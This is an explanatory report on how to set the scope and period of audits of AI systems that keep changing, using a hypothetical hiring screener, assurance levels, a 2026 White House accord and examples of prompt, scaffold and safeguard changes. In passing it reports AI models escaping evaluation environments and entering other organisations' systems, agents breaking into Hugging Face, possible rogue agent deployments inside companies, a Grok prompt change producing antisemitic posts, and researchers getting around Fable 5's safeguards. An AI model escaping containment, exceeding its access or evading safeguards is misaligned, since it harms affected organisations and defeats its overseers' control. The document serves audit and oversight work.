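# Setting the scope and period of an AI audit when the system keeps changing

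## What an audit covers and what changes in an AI system

An audit is an independent examination of something that other people need to rely on. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a standard set beforehand, and reports a conclusion to readers who could not have checked for themselves. The best-known audits are of company accounts, but auditors also examine food supply chains, factories and computer security. Audits of artificial intelligence are newer, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts them with audits in finance, health care and software, fields that already have standard tools, metrics and processes.

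Before testing starts, the auditor and the client have to agree on what the audit's conclusion will cover and what period it will apply to. Both are hard to settle for an AI system because its developers and users keep changing it. The system an auditor tested in March may differ from the one in use in May.

A hypothetical employer, a retail chain, receives 10,000 job applications a year and screens them with a language model, a program that reads and writes text. The employer rents the model from a provider, which runs it on its own computers and charges for each use. The employer's software sends the model an application and a job description, the model returns a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters read only the applications that score 60 or more. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, as Verma and colleagues note. The employer now wants an outside auditor to confirm that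 its screening gives women and men a fair chance.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call this kind of audit an assurance engagement. Engagement scoping means agreeing, before the audit starts, on its subject, criteria, dates, access and exclusions.

The audited object is what the conclusion is about. For the employer, it might be the rented model, the whole screening system, or the employer's procedures for checking that system, and a good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others. Published definitions of an AI audit differ on what the object is. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a recent MIT Press book that defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" concerning an AI system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include the company as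 well. Under their definition, auditors would verify what the developers of the most capable models claim about safety and security, and would evaluate the developers' practices along with their systems.

Criteria are the standards the auditor uses to judge the object. "Fair" is too vague to be a criterion, because two honest auditors could look at the same scores and disagree. The employer and its auditor could instead agree that women's pass rate in the screening must be at least 80% of men's, and vice versa.

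Evidence is whatever the auditor collects to decide whether the object meets the criteria. The employer's auditor could sample past scores, resubmit applications with only the applicant's sex changed, read the code and question the recruiters. Some of this requires records that may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional work, and that weak logging makes auditing even harder.

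The audit period is the date or span of time for which the conclusion holds. The level of assurance is the degree of confidence the auditor offers. Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but short of certainty, and it allows the auditor to make a positive statement, such as "the screening met the criterion". Limited assurance takes less work and allows the auditor to state only that nothing came to light to suggest the criterion was not met.

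Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines more of the company, and at the top level the auditor can rule out significant deception by it. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the upper two not yet feasible. An accountant can give either reasonable or limited assurance about the same set of accounts, whereas higher levels on this scale bring both more confidence and a broader audit. A client who chooses a level therefore also chooses part of the scope.

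Materiality is the threshold above which an error or omission matters to someone who relies on the audit. Suppose 5,000 women and 5,000 men applied, and 34% of the women and 40% of the men passed. The ratio is 0.34 / 0.40, or 85%, so the employer meets its criterion. If the auditor counted 20 women as passing who in fact failed, the women's true rate is 33.6% and the ratio is 84%, and nobody would act differently. If the auditor made that mistake for 150 women, the true rate is 31%, the ratio is 77.5% and the conclusion is wrong. Likewise, a change to the system is material if it is large enough that someone relying on the audit could reach a different decision.

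Management's representations are written statements in which the client vouches for things the auditor cannot fully check, for instance that no other version of the screening software was in use. They support the other evidence but do not replace it. Managers can vouch only for what they know, which is a significant limit when the AI is rented. The employer's managers can sign a statement about their own software, but a statement from them about what the provider did to the model last week would not be useful.

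### Why annual accounts are easy to fix in time

A company's financial year ends on a known day, say 31 December. The balance sheet shows what the company owned and owed at the end of that day, and the income statement shows what it earned and spent over the year. The company keeps trading while the auditors work in January and February, but January's sales belong to the next year's accounts and don't change the December balance. Each ledger entry has a date and usually an invoice or bank record behind it, and someone outside the company holds a copy of that record. When accountants find a mistake, they normally add a correcting entry and leave the original visible beside it.

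Accounts do involve judgement. Somebody has to estimate how many customers will never pay, and auditors use events after the year's end, such as a customer's bankruptcy in January, to assess the December figures. But these judgements all concern a date that has passed, and an auditor in February can still examine the company's finances as they stood on 31 December.

The employer's auditor may not be able to test in February the screening system that was running on 31 December unless someone kept every part of it, and several parts belong to the provider. Readers also want something different from an AI audit than from a financial audit. A bank that reads a company's accounts cares about the future too, but it does its own forecasting and expects the audit opinion to cover only the past year. Someone who reads an audit of a screening system mostly wants to know how it will treat the next applicant.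 Verma and colleagues cite a definition in which an audit assesses an entity's "past or present behavior" against predefined standards, which does not include next month's screening.

### The layers of an AI system

Several parties can change the employer's system, some much more often than others. The intervals below are rough orders of magnitude, and individual companies differ widely from them.

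| Layer | In the hiring system | Who can change it | Roughly how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, which determine how the model turns input into output | The provider; the employer too, if it pays for further training | Every few months |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go to the model with every application | The employer; the provider may add its own | Weekly to every few months |
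| Scaffold | The software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and instructions, and collects the score | The employer or its software supplier | Every few days or weeks |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as a lookup in a register of professional licences | The employer chooses them; their owners can alter them | Irregularly |
| Retrieved data | Job descriptions and hiring notes that the software finds and shows to the model | Personnel staff and automatic feeds | Daily |
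| Safeguards | Filters on what goes in and comes out, such as one that removes names | The provider and the employer | Every few weeks, or within hours of an incident |
| Serving infrastructure | The computers and programs that run the weights and route each request | The provider | Almost continuously, often without notice |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. A variant of a model is a model made by further training the original. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes the system's behaviour.

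The hiring case shows why the configuration counts as part of the system, along with the weights. Suppose a recruiter wants to avoid hiring people who leave after a month, and adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to mark down gaps in employment. Women take more parental leave than men, so their scores fall further. If their pass rate drops from 34% to 31%, the employer fails its own criterion, even though the weights haven't changed since the audit.

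The changes also add up quickly. If the provider replaces the weights twice in a year, and the employer edits the system prompt every month and the scaffold every two weeks, the system changes 2 + 12 + 26 = 40 times. If no two changes fall on the same day, the employer runs 41 versions of the system that year, for an average of nine days each. This count excludes changes to the retrieved data and the provider's servers. Most of the 40 changes will not affect the pass rates, but nobody can tell which ones those are before testing.

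Different parties also control different layers. The auditor has a contract with the employer, but the provider controls the weights, the serving infrastructure and some of the safeguards. The provider has signed no agreement with the auditor and may have thousands of other customers.

### Two views of what has to change

People who know auditing often regard its procedure as the stable part. On this view, an auditor who can agree on what to audit, set criteria, gather evidence, weigh materiality and word a conclusion can do so for any subject, and only the technical tests go out of date. Supporters of AI audits readily compare them to accountancy. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by an advocacy group, likens future AI auditors to financial accounting firms. Consistent with this view, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors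 keep up with frontier AI development?* attributes the difficulty to evaluation methods that develop more slowly than the systems.

None of the listed steps is specific to financial audits, so the view rests on more than an analogy. An auditor who has worked on a payroll system already knows to ask who can change it, to demand a record of changes, and to write down whatever the engagement leaves out. Security auditors routinely examine companies that release new software every day. Test applications that exposed bias in one model may well expose nothing in its successor, and the auditor will need a new set, but the reason for running the test and the way of reporting it stay the same.

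Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for the opposing view, that scoping itself has to be redone. They warn of "abstraction errors", wrong conclusions that come from treating one part of a company's AI as if it were the whole. They also think that conclusions go out of date along with the tests. Models, the surrounding software and users' behaviour all change, so an accurate finding may mislead "within days or weeks". They therefore want each finding to state validity conditions, which are facts that must remain true for the finding to stand, and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. They also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. They say developers currently have substantial influence over the timing and scope of outside assessments that use non-public information.

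They say only that an audit's conclusions "may" become misleading "in some respects" as they age, which is a judgement rather than a measured rate. They still draw on accountancy, calling for standard terms of engagement, quick borrowing from older industries, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

Both views accept that an audit needs an object and criteria. They disagree about whether terms the parties agree on the first day can describe a system that still exists when someone reads the conclusion. If the auditor can record and sample the employer's 40 changes, ordinary scoping works but takes more labour. If there are too many changes, and the provider controls too many of them, an auditor can follow the ordinary procedure correctly and still deliver a true statement about a system that the employer no longer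 uses.

### The White House accord

This question no longer concerns only specialists. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact that followed an alarming run of AI safety failures. Some of those failures happened during testing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts four cases in which Anthropic's models got out of evaluation environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

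In early December the companies and the administration added dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

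Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the accord's terms, which partly answer what these auditors will audit. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The external auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". On that wording, the audit covers company practices rather than the models themselves. The signatories also say the arrangement will give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", which is a different matter, because a monitor that watches for chemical-weapons advice can work perfectly while a model breaks into somebody's server.

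Later descriptions widened the gap. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), described the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. In the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The wording leaves unclear who does the monitoring. Stan's list of deadlines assigns it to the internal team and states no task for the auditor. The signed text should count for more than a paraphrase or a press statement, so the best reading is that the audit covers controls. But someone who had seen only the December wording would expect the auditor to judge the models.

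The published terms leave most of the rest of the scope undefined. They list no model versions or configurations and set no audit period or level of assurance. They cover unreleased models only by implication, through the word "training". The criterion is "as intended", and each company decides what it intends, so a company that intends little can pass easily. The minimum standards could provide a firmer criterion, but the companies may finish them a month after hiring the auditors who would apply them. The risks that the signatories name are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to other systems. If the retail chain's provider were one of the six, the chain would learn nothing from a clean result under the accord about how its screening treats women.

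As a one-page political pledge, the accord was unlikely to include the details of an engagement letter, the contract in which auditor and client fix the terms. Each company and the firm it hires must now settle those details, and people in the audit trade have objected to the lack of rules for their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have services to sell, Desai as head of an assessment firm that offers AI assurance, but the worry is sound, and a firm can easily undercut a competitor by offering a narrower audit. One firm might offer to test the controls on every model in training and deployment over six months, while another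 offers a week of interviews with the safety team about one released model. Under the accord's wording, both could truthfully report that they had assessed whether the controls were operating as intended.

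## Choosing the unit: a model, a system or a company

An auditor can examine a model, a system built around one or more models, or the company that develops them. The wording of the White House accord suggests auditing the company, while some later descriptions of it suggest auditing the models. The choice determines what evidence the auditor needs, what the conclusion can cover, and which changes will make the conclusion useless.

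### What each choice commits the auditor to

A model is usually the easiest of the three to test. The auditor picks one version, sends it inputs and records the outputs. For the retail chain, that could mean sending the rented model 2,000 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's sex, and comparing the scores. The auditor could then conclude that this version, with the prompt used in the test, scored women and men alike. That conclusion stops applying when the provider replaces the weights, and it never covers the chain's own prompt, its retrieved hiring notes or its pass mark of 60. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue more generally in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a benchmark score gives a limited view of how a whole system behaves, because deployed models sit among data pipelines, infrastructure and other models.

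To audit a system, the auditor needs evidence from the system as it runs, such as production settings, logs and past scores. The auditor could then conclude that from 1 March to 31 May women passed the chain's screening at no less than 80% of men's rate. This is much closer to what an applicant wants to know, but it may not hold in June, because a material change to any layer of the system can change the result.

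Aerospace auditors require evidence to come from the same level as the requirement, so a system-level fault calls for a system-level test. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) sets out this rule in a review of 58 publications on AI audits that look beyond the model. AI auditors often break the rule. The review describes an audit that claimed to cover systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the model's performance. It also cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

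A company audit uses records of release decisions, safety policies, incident reports and interviews, along with tests of selected models and systems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". From this evidence, an auditor might conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for every launch in the past year. That finding remains useful when the company releases a new model, but if the company dissolves the committee that approves releases, the finding becomes a poor guide to the next launch, even if the models stay the same.

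Companies don't readily give outsiders this evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. On those terms, investigators can establish facts about one incident but can't reach a general conclusion about the model or the company.

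Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access to a model's internals matters. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the internals the networks could see, how many queries they could make and how much computing power they had. Queries and computing power mattered more than internals when the networks estimated the gap in a model's average predictions for two groups. Access to internals was decisive when they had to catch a developer who reported the model's response to a different input as its response to the one in question. Both tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the results are only suggestive for a hiring system that runs on a language model, but they fit the practical difference between the units. An auditor can learn a lot about how the chain's screening treats women from ordinary queries and records, but needs access to internals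 to check whether a developer is reporting honestly.

### The argument for the company

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, should treat the company as the main unit. They base this argument on four kinds of abstraction error, the mistake of judging the whole company by one part.

Portfolio blindness comes from auditing only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. The developer has many others, including unfinished checkpoints, previews for partners, customised versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public chat app refuses to write malicious code, but never learn that a customer runs a copy in its own data centre without the filters.

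Changes to a system's configuration can mislead an auditor even when the model's weights stay the same. The developer might switch on a new tool, relax a filter, or route some users to a different model at certain times of day. If an auditor tests an assistant in March with web search off, and the developer turns search on in April, the March result doesn't show how the assistant handles instructions that an attacker hides on a web page. The discussion of configurations below covers the measured effects of such changes.

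Safe components can also form an unsafe system. A model may refuse to help with a burglary when asked outright. An agent built on the same model might split the job into a map search, a question about alarm systems and a delivery booking, and the model might help with each because none looks harmful on its own. An auditor who tests the model alone may instead judge a system too harshly. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls can keep a system low-risk even if its model has worrying capabilities.

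The last error is mismatched security boundaries. A developer may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, yet leave the servers that store the model's weights comparatively exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run them without those protections. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

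These examples make a strong case against auditing only the model, but only two of them, the unlisted model and the exposed weight store, require auditing the company. An auditor can't find either by examining the chat app more carefully. An auditor can catch configuration drift and unsafe assembly by examining the complete system in production and continuing to check it. A company audit helps with drift mainly by showing whether the developer controls its own changes.

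Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. They include hardware because large training runs need a lot of it, so an auditor who can account for the computing power has a way to notice undisclosed runs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature, and notes that nobody had proposed auditing whether the people involved understand their systems. It also describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators that sets conditions for access to systems, data and documents but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the developers' staff. An evaluator could meet that standard in full and still lack most of what is needed to reach a conclusion about a company.

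### What the assurance levels cost and allow

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) attach a duration and a rough cost to these ambitions. Brundage and colleagues give the costs "with very high uncertainty", and the example conclusions below paraphrase theirs.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Example conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions and settings of one system; some internal information about it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
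| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of key systems' internals; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for this deployment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | The auditor sees all major training runs, and computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size |
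| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The AAL-1 example concerns one system, and the AAL-2 example concerns one deployment. Only the AAL-3 example describes the company's activities as a whole. Auditors at AAL-2 look further into company practice than those at AAL-1, but they still assume that the areas they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. The strongest argument for choosing the company as the unit therefore depends on AAL-3 audits, which are not yet available.

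### Whether the 2026 estimates held

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in ways to protect intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The judgement about AAL-1 was sound. An existing review was counted among the first audits at that level. In it, METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft internal review and sample data from its own tests. METR's 2026 reviews show how closely such conclusions depend on particular models and documents. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.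 By 3 March it had a changed version, and it wrote a second review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", and found that the report did not adequately support it. That wording lets one argument cover several models, but the argument no longer applies once the company builds a more capable model.

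AAL-2 has been only partly achieved. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer "as an entity" instead of concentrating on a single model. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write out before answering, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust.

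The pilot matches or exceeds the breadth that AAL-2 requires but provides less assurance. METR states that it did not design the pilot for robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and companies could redact non-public details. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite safety comparisons between companies. A customer of one of the four companies therefore learns about the group but little about its own supplier.

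No audit published by early December 2026 appears to carry the AAL-2 label, so the mid-2026 estimate now looks somewhat optimistic. Krywko reported in September that there was no standard for what a rigorous audit entails and that experts disagreed about access and redaction. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage set up to promote frontier auditing, had only plans for audit pilots when he introduced it in *The Launch of AVERI*. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks unlikely, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

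### What a customer gets from a company audit

The best practical reason to audit a company is that the conclusions can remain valid when it releases a new model. If a developer releases three flagship models in a year, auditing all three at AAL-1 would cost an estimated $900,000 to $1.8 million in total. One AAL-2 audit of the company would cost an estimated $1 million or more. That is more than a single model audit, but not necessarily more per year if the conclusions hold for the whole year.

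The buyer of a particular product may still learn very little from the conclusion. A developer can have a careful release committee, secure servers and good incident reports, yet rent out a model that marks down applicants with gaps in their employment. Brundage and colleagues concentrate on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence. They leave companies that only deploy other developers' models, such as the retail chain, to other kinds of assessment.

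Company audits also need criteria, and the obvious source is developers' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these. Seven got zero for the involvement of internal audit, and companies tended to promise to develop protective measures without specifying them in advance. Such promises are as easy to meet as the accord's "as intended" criterion, and auditing the whole company doesn't make them stricter.

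### Laws that choose different units

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to both systems and models. Its high-risk rules depend on what a system is used for. Systems used in lending, social benefits and medical care, for example, have to undergo a "conformity assessment" before they go on the market (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). Hiring is also on the high-risk list, so the relevant unit for the retail chain is its screening system, regardless of who trained the model inside it.

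The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and fit into many products. Davis and colleagues explain that such a model becomes part of a general-purpose system once somebody builds it into a product. A duty on the model is efficient because one developer's work can serve thousands of customers, but meeting it can't show whether a particular customer's pass mark is fair. Davis and colleagues cite a criticism that the Act still focuses too much on risks from general-purpose models and too little on the systems built from them.

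Illinois chose the company as the unit to audit. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026), and developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

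The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes a developer's duty to produce a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. An Illinois auditor will therefore judge a company partly by checking documents about individual models. This is sensible because the company stays the same from one annual audit to the next while its list of models grows. But the auditor's conclusion concerns compliance with the Act, so a developer could file every report on time and still sell a model that suits the retail chain badly.

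### One developer's inventory

To see what each unit leaves out, suppose the chain's provider has the eleven items below, and an auditor could examine its main model, its chat app or the company. "Listed" means the auditor knows about the item but has not examined it. The last column assumes an AAL-2 audit with a budget for six items, which the auditor picks for their potential to cause severe harm.

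| Item | Audit of Flagship 3 | Audit of the chat app | Audit of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship 3, the main public model | Examined | Examined as used in the app | Examined |
| Small 3, a cheaper model that the retail chain rents | Left out | Left out | Listed |
| Flagship 2, an older model kept for existing customers | Left out | Left out | Listed |
| A variant of Flagship 3 with further training for a bank | Left out | Left out | Listed |
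| Flagship 4, an unreleased checkpoint | Left out | Left out | Examined |
| Chat app: Flagship 3 with filters, memory and web search | Left out | Examined | Examined |
| Rental service: Flagship 2, Flagship 3 and Small 3 with lighter filters | Left out | Left out | Listed |
| Coding agent: Flagship 3 in a scaffold that can run commands | Left out | Left out | Listed |
| Research agent: Flagship 4 with access to training code, for staff only | Left out | Left out | Examined |
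| Weight store: the servers that hold every checkpoint | Left out | Left out | Examined |
| Release committee and its records | Left out | Left out | Examined |

The model audit covers the weights inside the coding agent but not what the agent can do with them. The chat app audit gives the app's users a better answer, but the auditor never learns that the research agent exists. The company audit finds the research agent and the weight store, where the provider's most serious risks may well lie. However, the auditor only lists five of the items, and any conclusion about them assumes that they resemble the six the auditor examined.

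The chain depends on two of those five, Small 3 and the rental service. Its screening system is not in the table, because the chain built it and the provider may not know that it exists. The chain therefore needs an audit of its own system, whatever audits the provider commissions.

If the chain has complete records of past scores, the auditor can calculate the pass rates for women and men without knowing anything about the provider. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying frontier model or system, but that requirement is too strong for the chain's fairness criterion. The provider's conduct does matter once the chain wants to rely on the result next month, because the provider can replace Small 3 in the meantime.

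An audit can also combine these units. Davis and colleagues describe a design by Mökander and others that has separate parts for the model, the application and the governance around them. Most clients will not pay for all three, so they should choose based on the decision the report's reader has to make. An insurer that covers the provider against catastrophic losses should ask for the company audit, and a retailer that screens job applicants should ask for the system audit. Either way, the auditor should ask for the full inventory before agreeing to the scope, and attach it to the report with each item marked as examined, listed or left out.

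## Including prompts, scaffolds, tools and safeguards

When the retail chain audits its screening system, it has to decide which of the system's settings the audit's conclusion will cover, because the same weights can behave very differently in different products.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's underlying model has the same ability, but classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) block its users from most of it. An audit finding about what "the model" can do would therefore mislead one group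 of customers or the other.

### How much the setup can change a result

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *Results* table of November 2026 lists a score of 100% for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz,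 2026), that run used the setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the score on the standard setup was 70.3%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test because the scaffold discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes results from the standard setup, to compare models under equal conditions, along with results that show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. An auditor should start from the setup that the audit's readers use.

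The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Users can choose how much reasoning Astra does before it acts. With the Provider Adapter, scores stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% whatever the choice. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The worst score came at the "low" setting, below the 35.2% Astra scored with reasoning switched off. An auditor who tested only the two ends of the reasoning range would have missed the worst result, and one who tested only with the Provider Adapter would have thought the setting unimportant.

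Differences in other tests are usually smaller but still large enough to change a conclusion. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. That is a difference of 9.5 points, and researchers often present gains of 2 to 4 points between models as meaningful advances.

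Some apparent effects of a scaffold are partly due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a trial of three models with four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks, while noise between single runs was 0.133, or two tasks. An auditor should run the test several times before attributing a bad result to the scaffold.

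Success at games and coding is weak evidence of fairness or honesty, for which the findings are more mixed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, hands them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or about one more bad answer in every 14. Splitting often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different kind of question from the benchmark's. Gringras found that the question format alone changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, although the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

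The models differed widely around these averages. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Overall, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. An average across six models can't show how the retail chain's particular model behaves in its particular scaffold, though an auditor with a small budget might reasonably conclude from these percentages that good tests matter more than testing many configurations.

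*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that a scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without making it better overall. In the chain's case, two scaffolds could pass the same number of applicants but choose different people, and an overall score might not show the difference. The paper recommends testing several scaffolds when evaluating a model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when evaluating a deployed system. The second recommendation applies to the chain's auditor, who is evaluating a deployed system.

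Test results can also depend on how users reach a model. Most testers use a provider's API, the interface through which other software sends requests, while most of the public uses a chat app. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat app, using seven systems and nine benchmarks. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the API, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

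Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat apps' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated system prompts and varying the randomness and reasoning settings. This didn't reliably remove the difference. They could not confirm that each app and its API ran the same checkpoint, so part of the difference may come from the weights. An auditor has the same difficulty, so copying a chat app's visible settings is a poor substitute for testing the app. The retail chain uses its model through the API, so API tests are appropriate if they include the chain's own prompt, scaffold and data.

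### Changes made without new weights

Companies can change any of these layers in minutes. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt early on 14 May. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had added instructions such as not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people. It said the update was independent of the underlying language model and had been active for 16 hours. An auditor who tested Grok at one random hour in July would have had about a 2% chance of catching the problem. A timestamped log of prompt changes would have been much better evidence than another test.

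Anthropic changed Fable 5 more deliberately. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In its account, Anthropic does not mention changing the weights.

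By Anthropic's figures, the new classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. When it blocks a request, the user is told, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. If an auditor had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and found that the Amazon technique worked and that the product rarely refused ordinary debugging work, both findings would have been out of date by 1 July. A programmer who asked for Fable 5 in July would also have received some answers from a model the auditor had never examined.

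An auditor can't assume that safeguards only get stricter over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it to allow more harmless uses, all within the product's first few months.

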